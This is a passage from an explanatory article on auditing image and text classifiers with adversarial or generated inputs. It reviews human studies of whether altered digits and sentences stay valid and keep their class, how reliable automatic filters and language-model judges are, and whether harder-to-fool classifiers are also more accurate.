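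Riccio and Tonella trained both validators on the same images as the classifier under test. An auditor doesn't have those images but could train an autoencoder as a validator on the folder of scans, because autoencoders need no labels.

Neither validator can check label preservation, because each one receives only the altered image and measures how familiar it looks. If a search turns a 5 into a neat 3, the autoencoder copies the 3 accurately and the validator accepts it. The validator is right that the image is valid, but it can't detect that the digit used to be a 5. To do that, it would have to identify the digit in each image, which would make it a second classifier with errors of its own.

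### Do validators agree with people?

Riccio and Tonella compared the validators with 220 crowd workers. They used five programs to generate images that a classifier got wrong, judged by the seed's label:

- DeepXplore brightens or darkens an image, or covers parts of it.
- DLFuzz adds faint noise.
- Sinvad changes one number at a time in a latent vector.
- Feature Perturbations alters the output of a generator's early layers, which control broad features.
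- DeepJanus turns a digit into an outline and moves the points that define its curves.

Each program made 100 images from MNIST 5s and 100 from photographed house numbers showing a 5. All except DeepJanus also made 20 from ImageNet photographs of pizza. Two people classified each image, and the results below leave out disputed ones.

The two validators, SelfOracle and DAIV, agreed with people about whether images were valid 78% of the time on average across the three datasets. SelfOracle averaged 82% and DAIV 75%. Riccio and Tonella call this level of agreement a good match, but a validator that accepted every image would have scored 88% by the same calculation, because most of the images were valid.

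The published counts show what went wrong:

| Dataset | Images people called invalid | Rejected by DAIV | Rejected by SelfOracle | Images people called valid | Rejected by DAIV | Rejected by SelfOracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 19 | 0 | 0 | 459 | 138 | 60 |
| House numbers | 70 | 40 | 29 | 296 | 78 | 47 |
| ImageNet | 6 | 0 | 0 | 64 | 0 | 0 |

Even the autoencoders' success on house numbers is mostly an accident of how DeepJanus draws them. It produces black-and-white outlines, which look nothing like the colour photographs the autoencoders learned from. DAIV rejected all 76 of these drawings and SelfOracle rejected 75, although people could read 46 of the 76. Among the other images in the three datasets, people judged 65 invalid, of which DAIV rejected ten and SelfOracle none.

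People called 18 of DeepXplore's MNIST images invalid, but both validators accepted all 18. The validators rejected only images that people could read. DeepXplore sometimes made an image almost entirely black or white, and an autoencoder can probably copy a blank image easily. It has more trouble copying a legible digit on a background that isn't quite black, because every MNIST background is black.

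The validators accepted everything on ImageNet. ImageNet's photographs are so varied that the autoencoders learned to copy almost any texture, including those in Sinvad's images that people saw as meaningless patches. DAIV's anomaly set of celebrity faces didn't help, because the autoencoder could copy many of the faces too.

A validator like these could reject the images an auditor most needs to see. If only a few of the old forms contain barred 7s, the autoencoder may copy them badly, and the validator would then reject the unusual handwriting that the service is most likely to misread. Using the validator's score to decide which images people look at first would be safer than using it to reject images.

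### House numbers that became other numbers

Sinvad's house-number images show why the second test matters. The two people agreed about the validity of 74 of the 100 images and judged 67 of those 74 (90%) valid. The validators accepted all 74. But only 9% of the 67 valid images, or about six, still showed a 5. The rest were plausible house numbers with a different digit, such as a 1.

All 100 images were errors according to the seed's label, but people confirmed only about six. The classifier may also have been wrong about some of the images that had become other digits. Finding those errors would mean comparing its predictions with the digits that people saw.

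Label preservation varied a great deal between programs and datasets:

| Program | MNIST | House numbers | ImageNet (pizza) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 92% | 79% | 94% |
| DLFuzz | 99% | 50% | 95% |
| Sinvad | 58% | 9% | 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | 54% | 46% | 100% |
| DeepJanus | 93% | 9% | not tested |

DLFuzz's 50% on house numbers is surprising, because its noise is usually too faint to turn one digit into another. The figure may be partly due to people misreading the original photographs, which are small and blurry and sometimes include a neighbouring digit. If so, the photographs also account for some of the other programs' loss. Auditors can measure this effect by including unaltered images in the survey, as Tramèr and colleagues did.

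### From flagged images to confirmed errors

Maryam and colleagues applied both tests to the images from their genetic search over latent vectors. They used 364 crowd workers, and again two people judged each image. They compared variational autoencoders, GANs and diffusion models as generators.

With a GAN trained on MNIST and the larger of two step sizes, the search flagged 96 images as misclassified. People judged 67 of them valid, and 42 of those still showed the requested digit. Only these 42 images, 44% of those flagged, were confirmed errors, so an auditor who counted every flagged image would have reported more than twice as many errors as people could confirm.

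The share that survives depends on both the task and the generator. These are the results for the larger step:

| Task | Generator | Flagged | Valid | Valid with class kept | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Autoencoder | 99 | 73 | 36 | 36% |
| MNIST | GAN | 96 | 67 | 42 | 44% |
| MNIST | Diffusion | 87 | 35 | 12 | 14% |
| House numbers | Autoencoder | 66 | 26 | 8 | 12% |
| House numbers | GAN | 83 | 30 | 15 | 18% |
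| House numbers | Diffusion | 95 | 22 | 4 | 4% |
| Pizza | Autoencoder | 25 | 20 | 15 | 60% |
| Pizza | GAN | 99 | 86 | 44 | 44% |
| Pizza | Diffusion | 73 | 73 | 63 | 86% |

Ranking generators by how many errors they seem to find can put the worst one first. The diffusion model flagged the most images of house numbers, 95, but only four were confirmed errors, the fewest of the three generators. On pizza, the same type of generator did best. All 73 flagged images were valid, and 63 still showed pizza.

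Several differences between the tasks probably contribute to this gap. Changing a few strokes can turn one digit into another, whereas hardly any alteration would turn a pizza into another recognisable object. Pizza images could also pass the first test more easily, because any real-world object counted as valid, while a house number had to show a digit. The ImageNet classifier was only 75% accurate, compared with 95% for the house-number classifier, so the search may not have needed to change a pizza much to find an error.

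Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence across their results as a whole that larger steps reduce validity or label preservation, but the results for a particular generator can be very different. For diffusion on house numbers, the smaller step flagged 66 images, of which 26 were valid and 15 had kept their class. The larger step flagged 95 and produced only four confirmed errors. An auditor could try both step sizes on a small batch and have people check the results before running the full search.

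### What happens when people disagree

Riccio and Tonella excluded the 26 images that people disagreed about, so their 90% validity rate for Sinvad's house numbers is 67 out of 74. Maryam and colleagues also write that they excluded disagreements, but their validity rate for the GAN on MNIST, 69.79%, is 67 divided by all 96 flagged images. Any disputed images must therefore be among the 29 that didn't count as valid.

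Counting disputed images as unconfirmed, instead of dropping them, would lower the validity of Sinvad's house-number images from 90% to 67%. Dropping them makes a generator of ambiguous images look better than it should, because the most doubtful images no longer count against it. Counting them as unconfirmed also fits the definition of validity better, because a person can't confidently classify an image that two people disagree about. On ImageNet, people disagreed about half of Sinvad's 20 images, so its published rates there are based on only ten.

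An auditor should also decide in advance how to treat an image that one person reads as a 3 and the other as a 5. Both agree that it shows a digit, so it is valid in the loosest sense, but the service can't reasonably be blamed for answering 3 or 5.

The wording of the question can also affect the result. Merabishvili and colleagues told two people the intended class and asked whether the image was a valid example of it. This question combines the two tests, so a "no" could mean that the image showed nothing or that it showed another digit. Naming the class may also encourage people to see it. The pair settled disagreements by discussion, so every image has a verdict, but the verdicts don't show how many images were doubtful. A better question for an auditor is "Which digit is this?", with "none" and "can't tell" among the options and no mention of the seed or the prediction.

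### Better classifiers have more doubtful failures

Riccio and Tonella had found earlier that the quality of the classifier also affects how many failures are valid. In *Model-based Exploration of the Frontier of Behaviours for Deep Learning System Testing* (2020), they trained the same digit network twice, once well (99.11% accuracy on test images) and once badly (84.34%). They used DeepJanus to find images just beyond each version's decision boundary, and asked crowd workers which digit each image showed.

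People saw the seed's digit in 82 of the 90 images misclassified by the weaker classifier and 69 of the 90 misclassified by the stronger one. When they did see it, their confidence on a scale from −2 to 2 averaged 1.52 for the weaker classifier's images and 0.46 for the stronger one's. The survey offered only the ten digits as answers, so the stronger classifier's other 21 images could be smudges or clear examples of other digits.

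The pattern was stronger for two lane-keeping systems that steered a simulated car. Here Riccio and Tonella could check validity against an American road-design guideline that sets a minimum radius for curves. Of the roads on which the better system left its lane, only one in 142 met the guideline, compared with 56 of 229 for the worse system.

As a digit classifier improves, we should expect a smaller share of the generated images to expose real errors, because its decision boundary moves closer to where people also start to see a different digit. Searching near a bad classifier's boundary for images that change its label turns up plenty of clear 5s that it calls "3", while searching near a very good classifier's boundary mostly turns up images halfway between a 5 and a 3. For a perfect classifier like the one Freiesleben imagines, the share of confirmed errors would be zero.

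An auditor therefore can't assume that the 44% from one study will apply to another classifier. If 1,000 flips against one service yield 400 confirmed errors, 1,000 flips against a better service may yield 40. Comparing the two services by number of flips would miss this difference.

### Vision-language models as judges

A vision-language model, rather than a person, could inspect the images. In the Adversarial Scenario Attack, such a model checks whether each edit is plausible and keeps the main object. In DETECT, Chen and colleagues use one to judge relevance and to relabel images near the decision boundary.

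Chen and colleagues tested how well several models do these jobs by comparing them with 69 people, who answered 1,069 questions in total. They measured each model's agreement with individual answers and with the majority answer. On relabelling, every model except Mistral Small 3.1 came close to what Chen and colleagues call the human upper bound. Judging relevance was harder, and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking and OpenAI's o4-mini agreed best with people. They chose the Qwen model because it was also cheap and fast.

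These results are encouraging for simple questions about clear pictures, such as whether a face is wearing glasses. They don't show that a model can recognise an invalid image, because the questions were about which features had changed and which class an image belonged to. Chen and colleagues also warn against relying on general-purpose models for tasks that take expert knowledge, such as judging medical images or telling similar species apart. For their dog-breed classifier, they left out the relevance judgement.

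A judge's mistakes can also go unnoticed if the same judge checks the final result. Chen and colleagues retrained a glasses classifier partly on images that the Qwen model had labelled. They then tested it on other images that Qwen had labelled, and its accuracy rose from 93.5% to 100%. If Qwen consistently mistook heavy eye make-up for glasses, the classifier could learn the same mistake and still get a perfect score. Having people label a sample of the final test images would reveal this.

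Even a good judge can be unreliable when true errors are rare among the flagged images. Suppose a model judges 95% of images correctly, whether or not they expose an error. If 40 of 1,000 flagged images are true errors, roughly the rate for diffusion on house numbers, the model will confirm 38 of them. It will also wrongly confirm 48 of the other 960, so 48 of the 86 images it confirms will not be true errors. At the rate for diffusion on pizza, 860 in 1,000, it would confirm 817 true errors and only seven false ones.

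The hardest cases are ambiguous images, which a search near the decision boundary tends to find. There seems to be no published test of vision-language models as judges of such images. The closest evidence comes from *It's Not What the Image Shows* (2026), which had thirteen of these models label 200 ambiguous sentences, each containing a phrase that can be read literally or figuratively. The sentences sometimes came with a picture that the models were told to ignore.

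Adding a picture changed 20.5% of the models' labels when it showed the correct reading and 19.4% when it showed the wrong one. Where the two pictures led to different labels, only 37% of those labels had moved towards the reading shown, so the presence of a picture seems to have mattered more than its content. All thirteen models showed the effect, though it was smaller in the seven that passed a statistical test of whether they could replace human annotators.

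The models agreed with people equally often with and without a picture, even though about a fifth of the individual labels changed. The labels that became right must have roughly balanced those that became wrong. A stable agreement rate is therefore not enough for an auditor who wants to report particular images as errors, because each verdict has to be reliable by itself.

We can't assume that ambiguous digits would have the same effect, but it could easily arise in DETECT, because the judge sees other pictures next to the altered one. An auditor might get a different answer by showing a judge the seed next to the altered image than by showing the altered image alone.

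The auditor of the digit service could test a judge before using it. Ten people first read a few hundred images, including ordinary scans, smudges, and blends of two digits in varying proportions. The judge then classifies the same images several times, alone and next to other scans, with "none" and "can't tell" as options. On ordinary scans, it should agree with the majority of the people. On a blend that six people call a 5 and four call a 3, the best answer is "can't tell". A judge that confidently returns "5" every time would lead the auditor to count ambiguous images as errors by the service.

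## How often do altered sentences keep their meaning?

Validity and label preservation are both harder to achieve with altered sentences than with altered images. A speck on a scan may be too faint to see, but a reader sees every changed word, and one word can reverse the correct class. *AEON* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a program that changed the film review "Ultimately this is a frustrating patchwork" to "Ultimately this is a sparkling patchwork". The program kept the label "negative", so a classifier that correctly answered "positive" would appear to be wrong.

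A word change can also affect a sentence's meaning without affecting its grammar, or the reverse. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with the line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" Changing "summer's" to "winter's" alters the meaning but leaves the sentence grammatical, while changing "compare" to "compares" breaks the grammar but keeps the meaning.

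A sentence's meaning can change without changing its correct class, and the reverse is also possible. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning, but may change the correct class for a classifier that separates modern from Early Modern English. More often, the meaning changes and the class stays the same. A review that praises a film watched at home still praises it if "home" becomes "cinema". The same swap could change the correct class for an entailment classifier, which judges whether one sentence follows from another.

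### Five altered sentences

Two of the entailment examples from Zhao and colleagues show that it can be hard to judge whether an altered sentence keeps its meaning. In the first, discussed earlier, "The man is walking his dog" contradicts "The man wearing blue jean shorts is grilling". In the second, the search kept "The man walks among the large trees" fixed and altered "The man is lost in the woods", which is neutral because it may or may not be true given the fixed sentence. The judgements in the last column below are not part of the published results.

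| Altered sentence | Change in prediction | Did the correct class survive? |
|---|---|---|
| The man is walking by the dog. | contradiction → entailment | Probably, and "entailment" is wrong anyway |
| A man is winning a race. | contradiction → neutral | Only if he is the man at the grill |
| The man is lost at the woods. | contradiction → neutral | Yes, so the new prediction is right |
| The man is crying in the woods. | neutral → contradiction | Yes, so the new prediction is wrong |
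| The man is lost in a bed. | neutral → contradiction | Probably not, so the new prediction is right |

Only two of the five flips clearly expose a new error. In the third row, if the published table is correct, the classifier was wrong about the original sentence and right about the ungrammatical altered one. The examples about the race and the bed both came from searches against TreeLSTM, the most accurate of the three classifiers, which fits the earlier finding that better classifiers have more doubtful failures.

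### How programs swap words

Most human studies of altered text have looked at programs that replace individual words, rather than at searches through a latent space. A well-known one is TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, designed for score access. It works as follows:

1. Delete each word in turn and measure how much the classifier's score changes. Start with the word that matters most.
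2. Find up to 50 words whose vectors are close to that word's vector, and keep those that are the same part of speech. (A word's vector is a list of numbers that a model has learned from how people use the word.)
3. Try each replacement, and drop it if the vector for the whole sentence moves too far from the original.
4. If any remaining replacement flips the prediction, return the version most similar to the original. Otherwise, keep the replacement that lowers the score most and go on to the next word.

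Steps 2 and 3 are meant to preserve grammar and meaning without needing a person to read the sentences. Other programs use similar filters, and an auditor could apply the same filters to sentences from any search.

### What automatic filters miss

Opposites can get high similarity scores because people use them in similar contexts. Huang and colleagues report that the vectors BERT, a widely used language model, gives to "reject" and "accept" have a similarity of 0.846, where 1 means that the vectors point in the same direction. "Tom" and "Jack" score 0.978, although swapping them could easily change an entailment answer. Comparing whole sentences doesn't solve this, because the unchanged words keep the score high.

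Using a dictionary instead of vectors doesn't guarantee synonyms either. In *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?*, Chiang and Lee (2022) examined 26,600 replacements by PWWS, a program that takes synonyms from WordNet. Only 20.2% matched the original word's meaning in the sentence, while 75.4% matched a different meaning of that word. For example, "urge" can replace "recommend" in travel advice, but not in "I highly recommend it". Software decided which meaning each sentence used, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

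Grammar checkers miss many errors that people notice. In *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) found that LanguageTool, a free checker, flagged 17.7% of altered texts, while readers saw errors in 38.9%. Even a perfect grammar checker would accept the "sparkling patchwork", because the phrase is grammatical.

A filter can use a language model to estimate how likely each word is in its context, then reject sentences with very unlikely words. This catches some strange wording but doesn't detect changes in meaning. It isn't very reliable even for judging naturalness. Given a natural and an unnatural sentence, Huang and colleagues' version would score the natural one higher about 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

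An entailment model can check whether the original and altered sentences each follow from the other. This should catch "sparkling", but it would also reject the harmless change from "home" to "cinema". Entailment models also make mistakes on altered text. *Adversarial GLUE* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) tested six language models on entailment pairs chosen to be difficult, many of them altered by programs, and accuracy ranged from 15% to 58%. Newer models probably do better, but if the auditor is testing an entailment classifier, the entailment model used as a filter may make the same mistakes.

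Huang and colleagues measured how much filtering helps. Four word-level programs altered 8,000 texts and reported 3,262 classifier errors. The researchers had three people judge each of 500 reported errors. Of these, 44% were false alarms because the correct class had changed. The meaning had changed in 71%, 57% read unnaturally, and only 15% had neither problem. After the researchers filtered with their own combination of similarity and likelihood, 26% were still false alarms.

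Huang and colleagues conclude that only 1,435 of the 8,000 texts exposed real errors, but that figure is the number of false alarms (44% of 3,262). The number of real errors would be the other 56%, or about 1,830.

### Why studies of the same program disagree

Jin and colleagues had two people compare 100 altered sentences per task with the originals, choosing between "similar", "ambiguous" and "dissimilar". The average similarity was 0.91 for film reviews and 0.86 for entailment, on a scale from 0 to 1. Morris and colleagues got a much less favourable result for TextFooler by instead asking people to rate, from 1 to 5, whether "the changes between these two passages preserve the original meaning". They argue that people tend to call two sentences similar if most of the words match, even when the meaning differs.

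For each program and dataset, 100 successful alterations each received ten ratings of whether they preserved the original meaning. TextFooler's alterations averaged 3.28, and those of another program, GeneticAttack, averaged 2.70. A rating of 4 means "agree", so neither program generally preserved the meaning.

Morris and colleagues then used human ratings to set stricter limits for TextFooler. They required a similarity of at least 0.9 between swapped words and 0.98 between sentences, and added a grammar checker. The average meaning rating rose to about 4, but the program now rarely found a flip:

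| Dataset | Success rate before | Success rate after |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Yelp reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Short film reviews | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| SNLI entailment | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| MultiNLI entailment | 95.1% | 14.8% |

Strict limits also block reasonable alterations, so not all the lost flips were false alarms. One negative review contained the phrase "could be a passable date film". TextFooler changed "passable" to "presentable", and the classifier switched to "positive". Most people would probably still read the review the same way, but the stricter version found no flip for it.

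Dyrmishi and colleagues asked people to judge the class of reviews as well as whether their meaning had survived, which helps to explain the disagreement. They used nine programs to alter the reviews. Each of the 378 participants labelled a mix of five altered and five original reviews as positive or negative, one at a time and never two versions of the same review. Participants later saw each altered review paired with its original and rated from 1 to 4 how well the meaning had survived.

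| Program | Readers chose the original class | Meaning preserved (1–4) | Readers suspected a computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 55.4% | 1.70 | 50.6% |
| CLARE | 55.4% | 1.70 | 55.9% |
| PSO | 63.5% | 1.99 | 68.5% |
| BERTAttack | 71.1% | 2.07 | 63.9% |
| PWWS | 74.8% | 2.09 | 65.5% |
| FGA | 84.2% | 2.67 | 46.5% |
| TextFooler | 85.9% | 2.47 | 61.5% |
| Kuleshov | 86.8% | 2.09 | 63.9% |
| IGA | 87.5% | 2.58 | 59.1% |
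| Unaltered reviews | 88.8% | – | 21.4% |

TextFooler often damages the meaning of a review but rarely its sentiment, so both earlier results can be right. The same is true of GeneticAttack. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), which introduced it, reports that people classified the altered texts correctly, and FGA, a faster version, scored 84.2% here. In *BERT is Robust!* (2021), Hauser, Meng and colleagues applied a stricter standard. They combined people's ratings of individual word swaps with a probability calculation, and concluded that 96% to 99% of the attacks they analysed didn't preserve meaning.

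Across all nine programs, readers chose the original class for 71.9% of the altered reviews. The other 28.1% had not necessarily all changed class, because readers also disagreed with the labels of 11.2% of the unaltered reviews. If readers misjudge altered and unaltered reviews equally often, about 22% of the altered ones must have reversed their sentiment. But the figure would be the same if about 44% had become so unclear that people guessed. Readers could answer only "positive" or "negative", so their answers are consistent with either explanation.

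Dyrmishi and colleagues found no correlation between the number of changed words and whether readers chose the original class. An auditor therefore can't assume that a sentence with one changed word is more likely to keep its original class than a sentence with five.

### How many sentences survive a strict check?

Wang, Xu and colleagues built Adversarial GLUE, a set of difficult test sentences, by filtering altered sentences produced by many programs. They trained crowd workers on 20 ordinary examples with answers and kept the workers who got at least 85% right. Five workers then labelled each altered example, which stayed in the set only if at least four of them chose the original label.

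About 10% of the examples survived the whole process. According to the paper's detailed results, automatic checks removed 60% to 80% before anyone read them, because they failed to fool other classifiers or because too many words had changed. Workers' disagreement removed 30% to 40% of the rest and a changed label removed another 20% to 30%, so between about a third and a half of the examples that people read survived. These results differ from the paper's summary, which attributes the 90% loss to changed meanings and misled annotators.

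Even this may not be typical of the programs' output, because people read only examples that had fooled three classifiers. An example whose correct class has changed is especially likely to fool all three.

The workers' disagreement was severe. A common measure is kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. For two people, *Judge's Verdict* (2025) defines it as

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e)

where P_o is how often they agree and P_e is how often they would agree by chance. If two people agree on 80% of reviews and would agree on 50% by chance, kappa is 0.6. On Adversarial GLUE's altered examples, a version of kappa for larger groups averaged between 0.11 and 0.38 before the human filtering, depending on the task. For many of these sentences, there was no clear correct class for a classifier to miss.

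### When language models write and judge the sentences

Language models can now rewrite whole sentences fluently, which removes much of the awkward wording, but the rewrites can still change the class. *Beyond Global Scalars* (2026) describes 16,000 human-written texts altered with the help of six language models. Three people checked 300 pairs, with a kappa of 0.71, and found at least 92% of the rewrites fluent and faithful to the topic. GPT-4o gave average ratings between 4.0 and 4.9 out of 5, depending on the type of alteration. These results don't show how often the rewrites kept their class, because a text can change class while staying on topic, as when a positive review of a film becomes a negative one.

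GPT-4o's ratings can also be harsh. *LBA* (2026) used GPT-4o to assess film reviews altered by five word-swapping methods. Between 61% and 66% of the reviews passed the check for preserved meaning, and only 28% to 38% passed for fluency.

The most direct comparison of model judges with people is in *Truth or Twist?* (Wang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025). Five language models rewrote texts to change the correct class, and 15 models judged whether it had changed. An auditor needs the same judgement, but hopes that the class has stayed the same. Ninety people labelled a sample, with at least two people per text and a kappa of 0.55.

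Even the best judge's estimate of the share of texts that had changed class differed from the human result by 22.78 percentage points on average. Judges usually counted too many changes for film reviews, and they counted too few for entailment. The human result for entailment is a little suspicious, since people found that the class had changed in every sampled text for every model and method.

The best judges had no extra training on the task's dataset and came from a different model family than the model that altered the texts. Models with that extra training classified ordinary texts more accurately, but their judgements of altered texts matched people's less often. An auditor therefore shouldn't choose a judge by its accuracy on ordinary text.

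Other researchers have seen LLM judges overrate damaged text. *YESciEval* (2025) reports that a small Llama model's scores broadly matched people's for ordinary scientific answers, but were too high for deliberately damaged ones. Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, found that a larger Llama model gave high similarity scores to rewrites that kept only fragments of the original. They recommend using GPT-4o instead.

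### A procedure for an auditor

The studies suggest having people read a random sample first, then using their answers to decide how far to trust any automatic check. An auditor of a text classifier could proceed as follows:

1. Draw 200 flips at random, before any filtering. Include both the seed and the altered sentence, which makes 400 texts.
2. Have three people classify each text, without showing anyone both versions or the classifier's predictions. Offer "none" and "can't tell" as well as the task's classes.
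3. Count a true error if all three choose the same class for the altered sentence and the classifier chose another. Count disputed sentences as unconfirmed. If people confirm 120 of the 200, the share among all the flips is probably between 53% and 67%.
4. Compare the readers' answers for each seed and its altered version. This shows how often the class survived, and whether the classifier was already wrong about the seed. If the auditor wants to explain what caused a flip, other readers can then see the pair and rate whether the meaning survived.
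5. Run the automatic filters on the same 200 pairs: grammar and likelihood first, because they are cheap, then similarity and entailment. Check how many confirmed errors each filter would have rejected. Use the filters to decide what people read next, not to discard sentences.
6. If there are too many flips to read, test a language model as a judge on the 400 texts. Add about 50 sentences that somebody has deliberately reversed and 50 careful paraphrases, as *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) recommends in outline. The judge should change its answer for the first group and keep it for the second, and its kappa with each reader should be about as high as the readers' kappa with one another.
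7. Have people read every sentence that the auditor plans to report as an individual error. Send any that the first three dispute to two more readers, and require four of the five to agree, as Wang, Xu and colleagues did.

The first sample requires 1,200 classifications. Huang and colleagues' workers answered about 40 questions in 15 to 25 minutes, so at that pace the sample would take 8 to 13 hours. Long documents would take longer, and specialised ones would need expert readers.

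## Are classifiers that are harder to fool also more accurate?

Reading flips one by one confirms particular errors, but it is slow and doesn't give an error rate. Zhao and colleagues propose judging a whole classifier without reading anything, by running the search from many inputs and averaging the latent distance Δz. They claim that this can evaluate accuracy, based on experiments in which it took larger changes to flip the answers of more accurate classifiers.

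The pattern in their data is real, but later experiments also found the opposite pattern, and some simple examples show that no set of distances can determine accuracy.

### The measured distances

Zhao and colleagues compared two digit classifiers and three entailment classifiers. One of the digit classifiers is a random forest, a set of five decision trees that vote. The simplest entailment classifier averages a sentence's word vectors, the LSTM processes the words in order, and TreeLSTM also uses the sentence's grammatical structure.

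| Task | Classifier | Accuracy | Average Δz | Share of inputs for which its Δz was the largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Random forest | 90.45% | 1.24 | 22% |
| Digits | LeNet | 98.71% | 1.61 | 78% |
| Entailment | Word average | 62.04% | 0.12 | 15% |
| Entailment | LSTM | 69.60% | 0.14 | 18% |
| Entailment | TreeLSTM | 89.04% | 0.26 | 66% |

The digit averages cover 100 test images, and the entailment averages cover 1,260 test sentences. The differences were statistically significant (p < 0.0005) under a sign test, which checks how often one classifier's distance exceeds another's.

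That test shows that LeNet is harder to flip than this random forest, but five classifiers across two tasks are too few to show that more accurate classifiers are harder to flip in general. If distance were unrelated to accuracy, it would still rank the two digit classifiers in order of accuracy half the time and the three entailment classifiers one time in six. It would get both orders right about one time in twelve.

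Zhao and colleagues trained one series of digit classifiers with a single hidden layer of 2 to 1,024 neurons, and another with different rates of dropout, which randomly switches off some neurons during training. In both series, average Δz and accuracy followed similar trends. They then trained 80 MNIST classifiers that differed in layer sizes, regularisation (methods that discourage overfitting) and amount of training data. They report a "strong" correlation between accuracy and average Δz across these classifiers, but give no coefficient.

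The 80 classifiers are the best evidence for the proposal, but an auditor would usually compare classifiers that are closer in quality and more varied in design. A network with two hidden neurons can't reliably tell ten digits apart. If the 80 included networks that limited, the correlation could be strong overall and still be useless for choosing between two services that are 97% and 98% accurate.

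Zhao and colleagues also ran a small pilot study with people. They altered 20 digits, once to fool the random forest and once to fool LeNet, and collected 13 responses per question. People said the random forest images looked handwritten 88% of the time, compared with 71% for the LeNet images. Asked which altered image was closer to the original, they chose the random forest image 87% of the time. The study also used 20 sentence pairs, with four responses per question. People judged the sentences made to fool the LSTM grammatical 86% of the time and similar to the original 81% of the time, compared with 78% and 58% for TreeLSTM.

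People's judgements about which changes were larger therefore matched latent distance. The difference in grammar is about six answers out of 80 and could easily be due to chance. The digit result is a bigger problem for the proposal, because the images made to fool the better classifier looked less natural. This fits the earlier finding that better classifiers have more doubtful failures. Nobody asked the participants which digit they saw, so LeNet's extra distance may come partly from images that no longer showed the original digit, or any digit.

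### Why distance and accuracy might go together

An invented example shows when we should expect the link. Suppose that 3s and 5s are equally common and differ along a single latent coordinate. The 3s are normally distributed around −2 and the 5s around +2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The best classifier answers "3" below 0 and "5" above it. Here it is alongside some worse ones:

| Classifier | Accuracy | Average distance to the nearest flip |
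|---|---|---|
| Boundary at 0 | 97.7% | 2.02 |
| Boundary at 0, but also answers "3" between 1.9 and 2.1 | 93.7% | 1.29 |
| Boundary at 1 | 92.0% | 2.08 |
| Boundary at 2 | 75.0% | 2.40 |

The second classifier has a narrow strip of errors in the middle of the 5s. Only 8% of the 5s fall inside the strip, but most of the others are now close to it, so the average distance drops sharply. Moving the boundary to 1 or 2 causes more errors but increases the average distance, because the 3s end up much further from the boundary. Less accurate classifiers therefore have a lower average distance when they make scattered errors among typical inputs, but can have a higher one when they favour one class too much.

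More training data probably removes many scattered errors, and one experiment fits this explanation well. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) used a program to draw the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, randomly shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated. They trained networks of the same design on between 250 and 40,000 of these images. They used each network's gradients to look for small changes to the drawing settings that would make the network misread the letter. The changes kept the letter the same, so every misreading they found was a true error on an image that the program could have drawn anyway.

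Networks trained on more data made fewer mistakes on ordinary test images and were also harder to fool in this way. Stutz and colleagues found the same with real handwritten characters, using a separate generator for each class instead of the drawing program. The link was weaker for Fashion-MNIST's pictures of clothes, where the generated images were less like real ones. Training on the adversarial examples also improved accuracy on ordinary images, especially when training data was scarce.

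Stutz and colleagues argue that resisting realistic adversarial examples is "essentially generalization", meaning good performance on new data, because an error on a realistic image could appear in any ordinary test. They are right about each error, but such errors may still be rare. The theorem of Diochnos and colleagues shows that, when inputs are random bits, a classifier can be wrong on only 1% of inputs and still have an error close to most of them.

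Stutz and colleagues also needed labels, which the auditor lacks, to train one generator per class and to recognise errors. For a given design, they varied only the amount of training data. They point out that different designs and training methods may combine accuracy and robustness differently. Two competing digit services will usually differ in both design and training method.

### Accurate classifiers that are easy to fool

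Comparisons between designs have sometimes found that classifiers that are harder to fool are less accurate. In *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2018) used gradients to alter the pixels of images given to 18 ImageNet classifiers, and measured the smallest change that produced a chosen wrong answer. AlexNet, the oldest network, was the hardest to fool and 56.9% accurate, while NASNet was the easiest to fool and the most accurate, at 82.7%.

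They fitted a formula for the largest change to any one pixel value:

distortion = [2.9 · ln(1 − accuracy) + 6.2] × 10⁻²

This gives about 0.038 for AlexNet and 0.011 for NASNet. Each time the error rate halves, the distortion falls by 0.02.

The formula makes the trade-off look more regular than it is. Su and colleagues fitted it to only six of the eighteen classifiers, the ones on the "Pareto frontier", where no other classifier is both more accurate and harder to fool. Within any such group, a more accurate classifier has to be easier to fool, since otherwise the less accurate one would not be on the frontier. The other twelve include a small MobileNet that was only 59.1% accurate and among the easiest to fool. Within three families of networks, the deeper versions were both more accurate and slightly harder to fool by this measure.

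*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves that for some data a trade-off between robustness and accuracy is unavoidable. In its example, each input belongs to class +1 or −1. One strong feature of the input equals the class 95% of the time. The input also has many weak features, each a normally distributed number whose average is very slightly above zero for class +1 and very slightly below zero for class −1.

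Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each leaning toward the correct class by 0.03 with a standard deviation of 1. Their average has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so a classifier that uses the sign of this average is right 99.9% of the time. But an attacker can shift every weak feature by 0.06, which is tiny compared with its normal variation. This moves the average from about +0.03 to −0.03 and makes the classifier almost always wrong. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, but a shift of 0.06 can't fool it.

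The proof shows that no classifier can avoid this. Suppose a classifier is 99% accurate. The strong feature is misleading for 5% of inputs, and the classifier can be wrong on at most a fifth of those, since its total error is 1%. So when the strong and weak features conflict, it must follow the weak ones at least 80% of the time. The attack creates the same conflict in the other 95% of inputs, where the strong feature is right. The classifier then gets at most a fifth of them right, which is 19% of all inputs.

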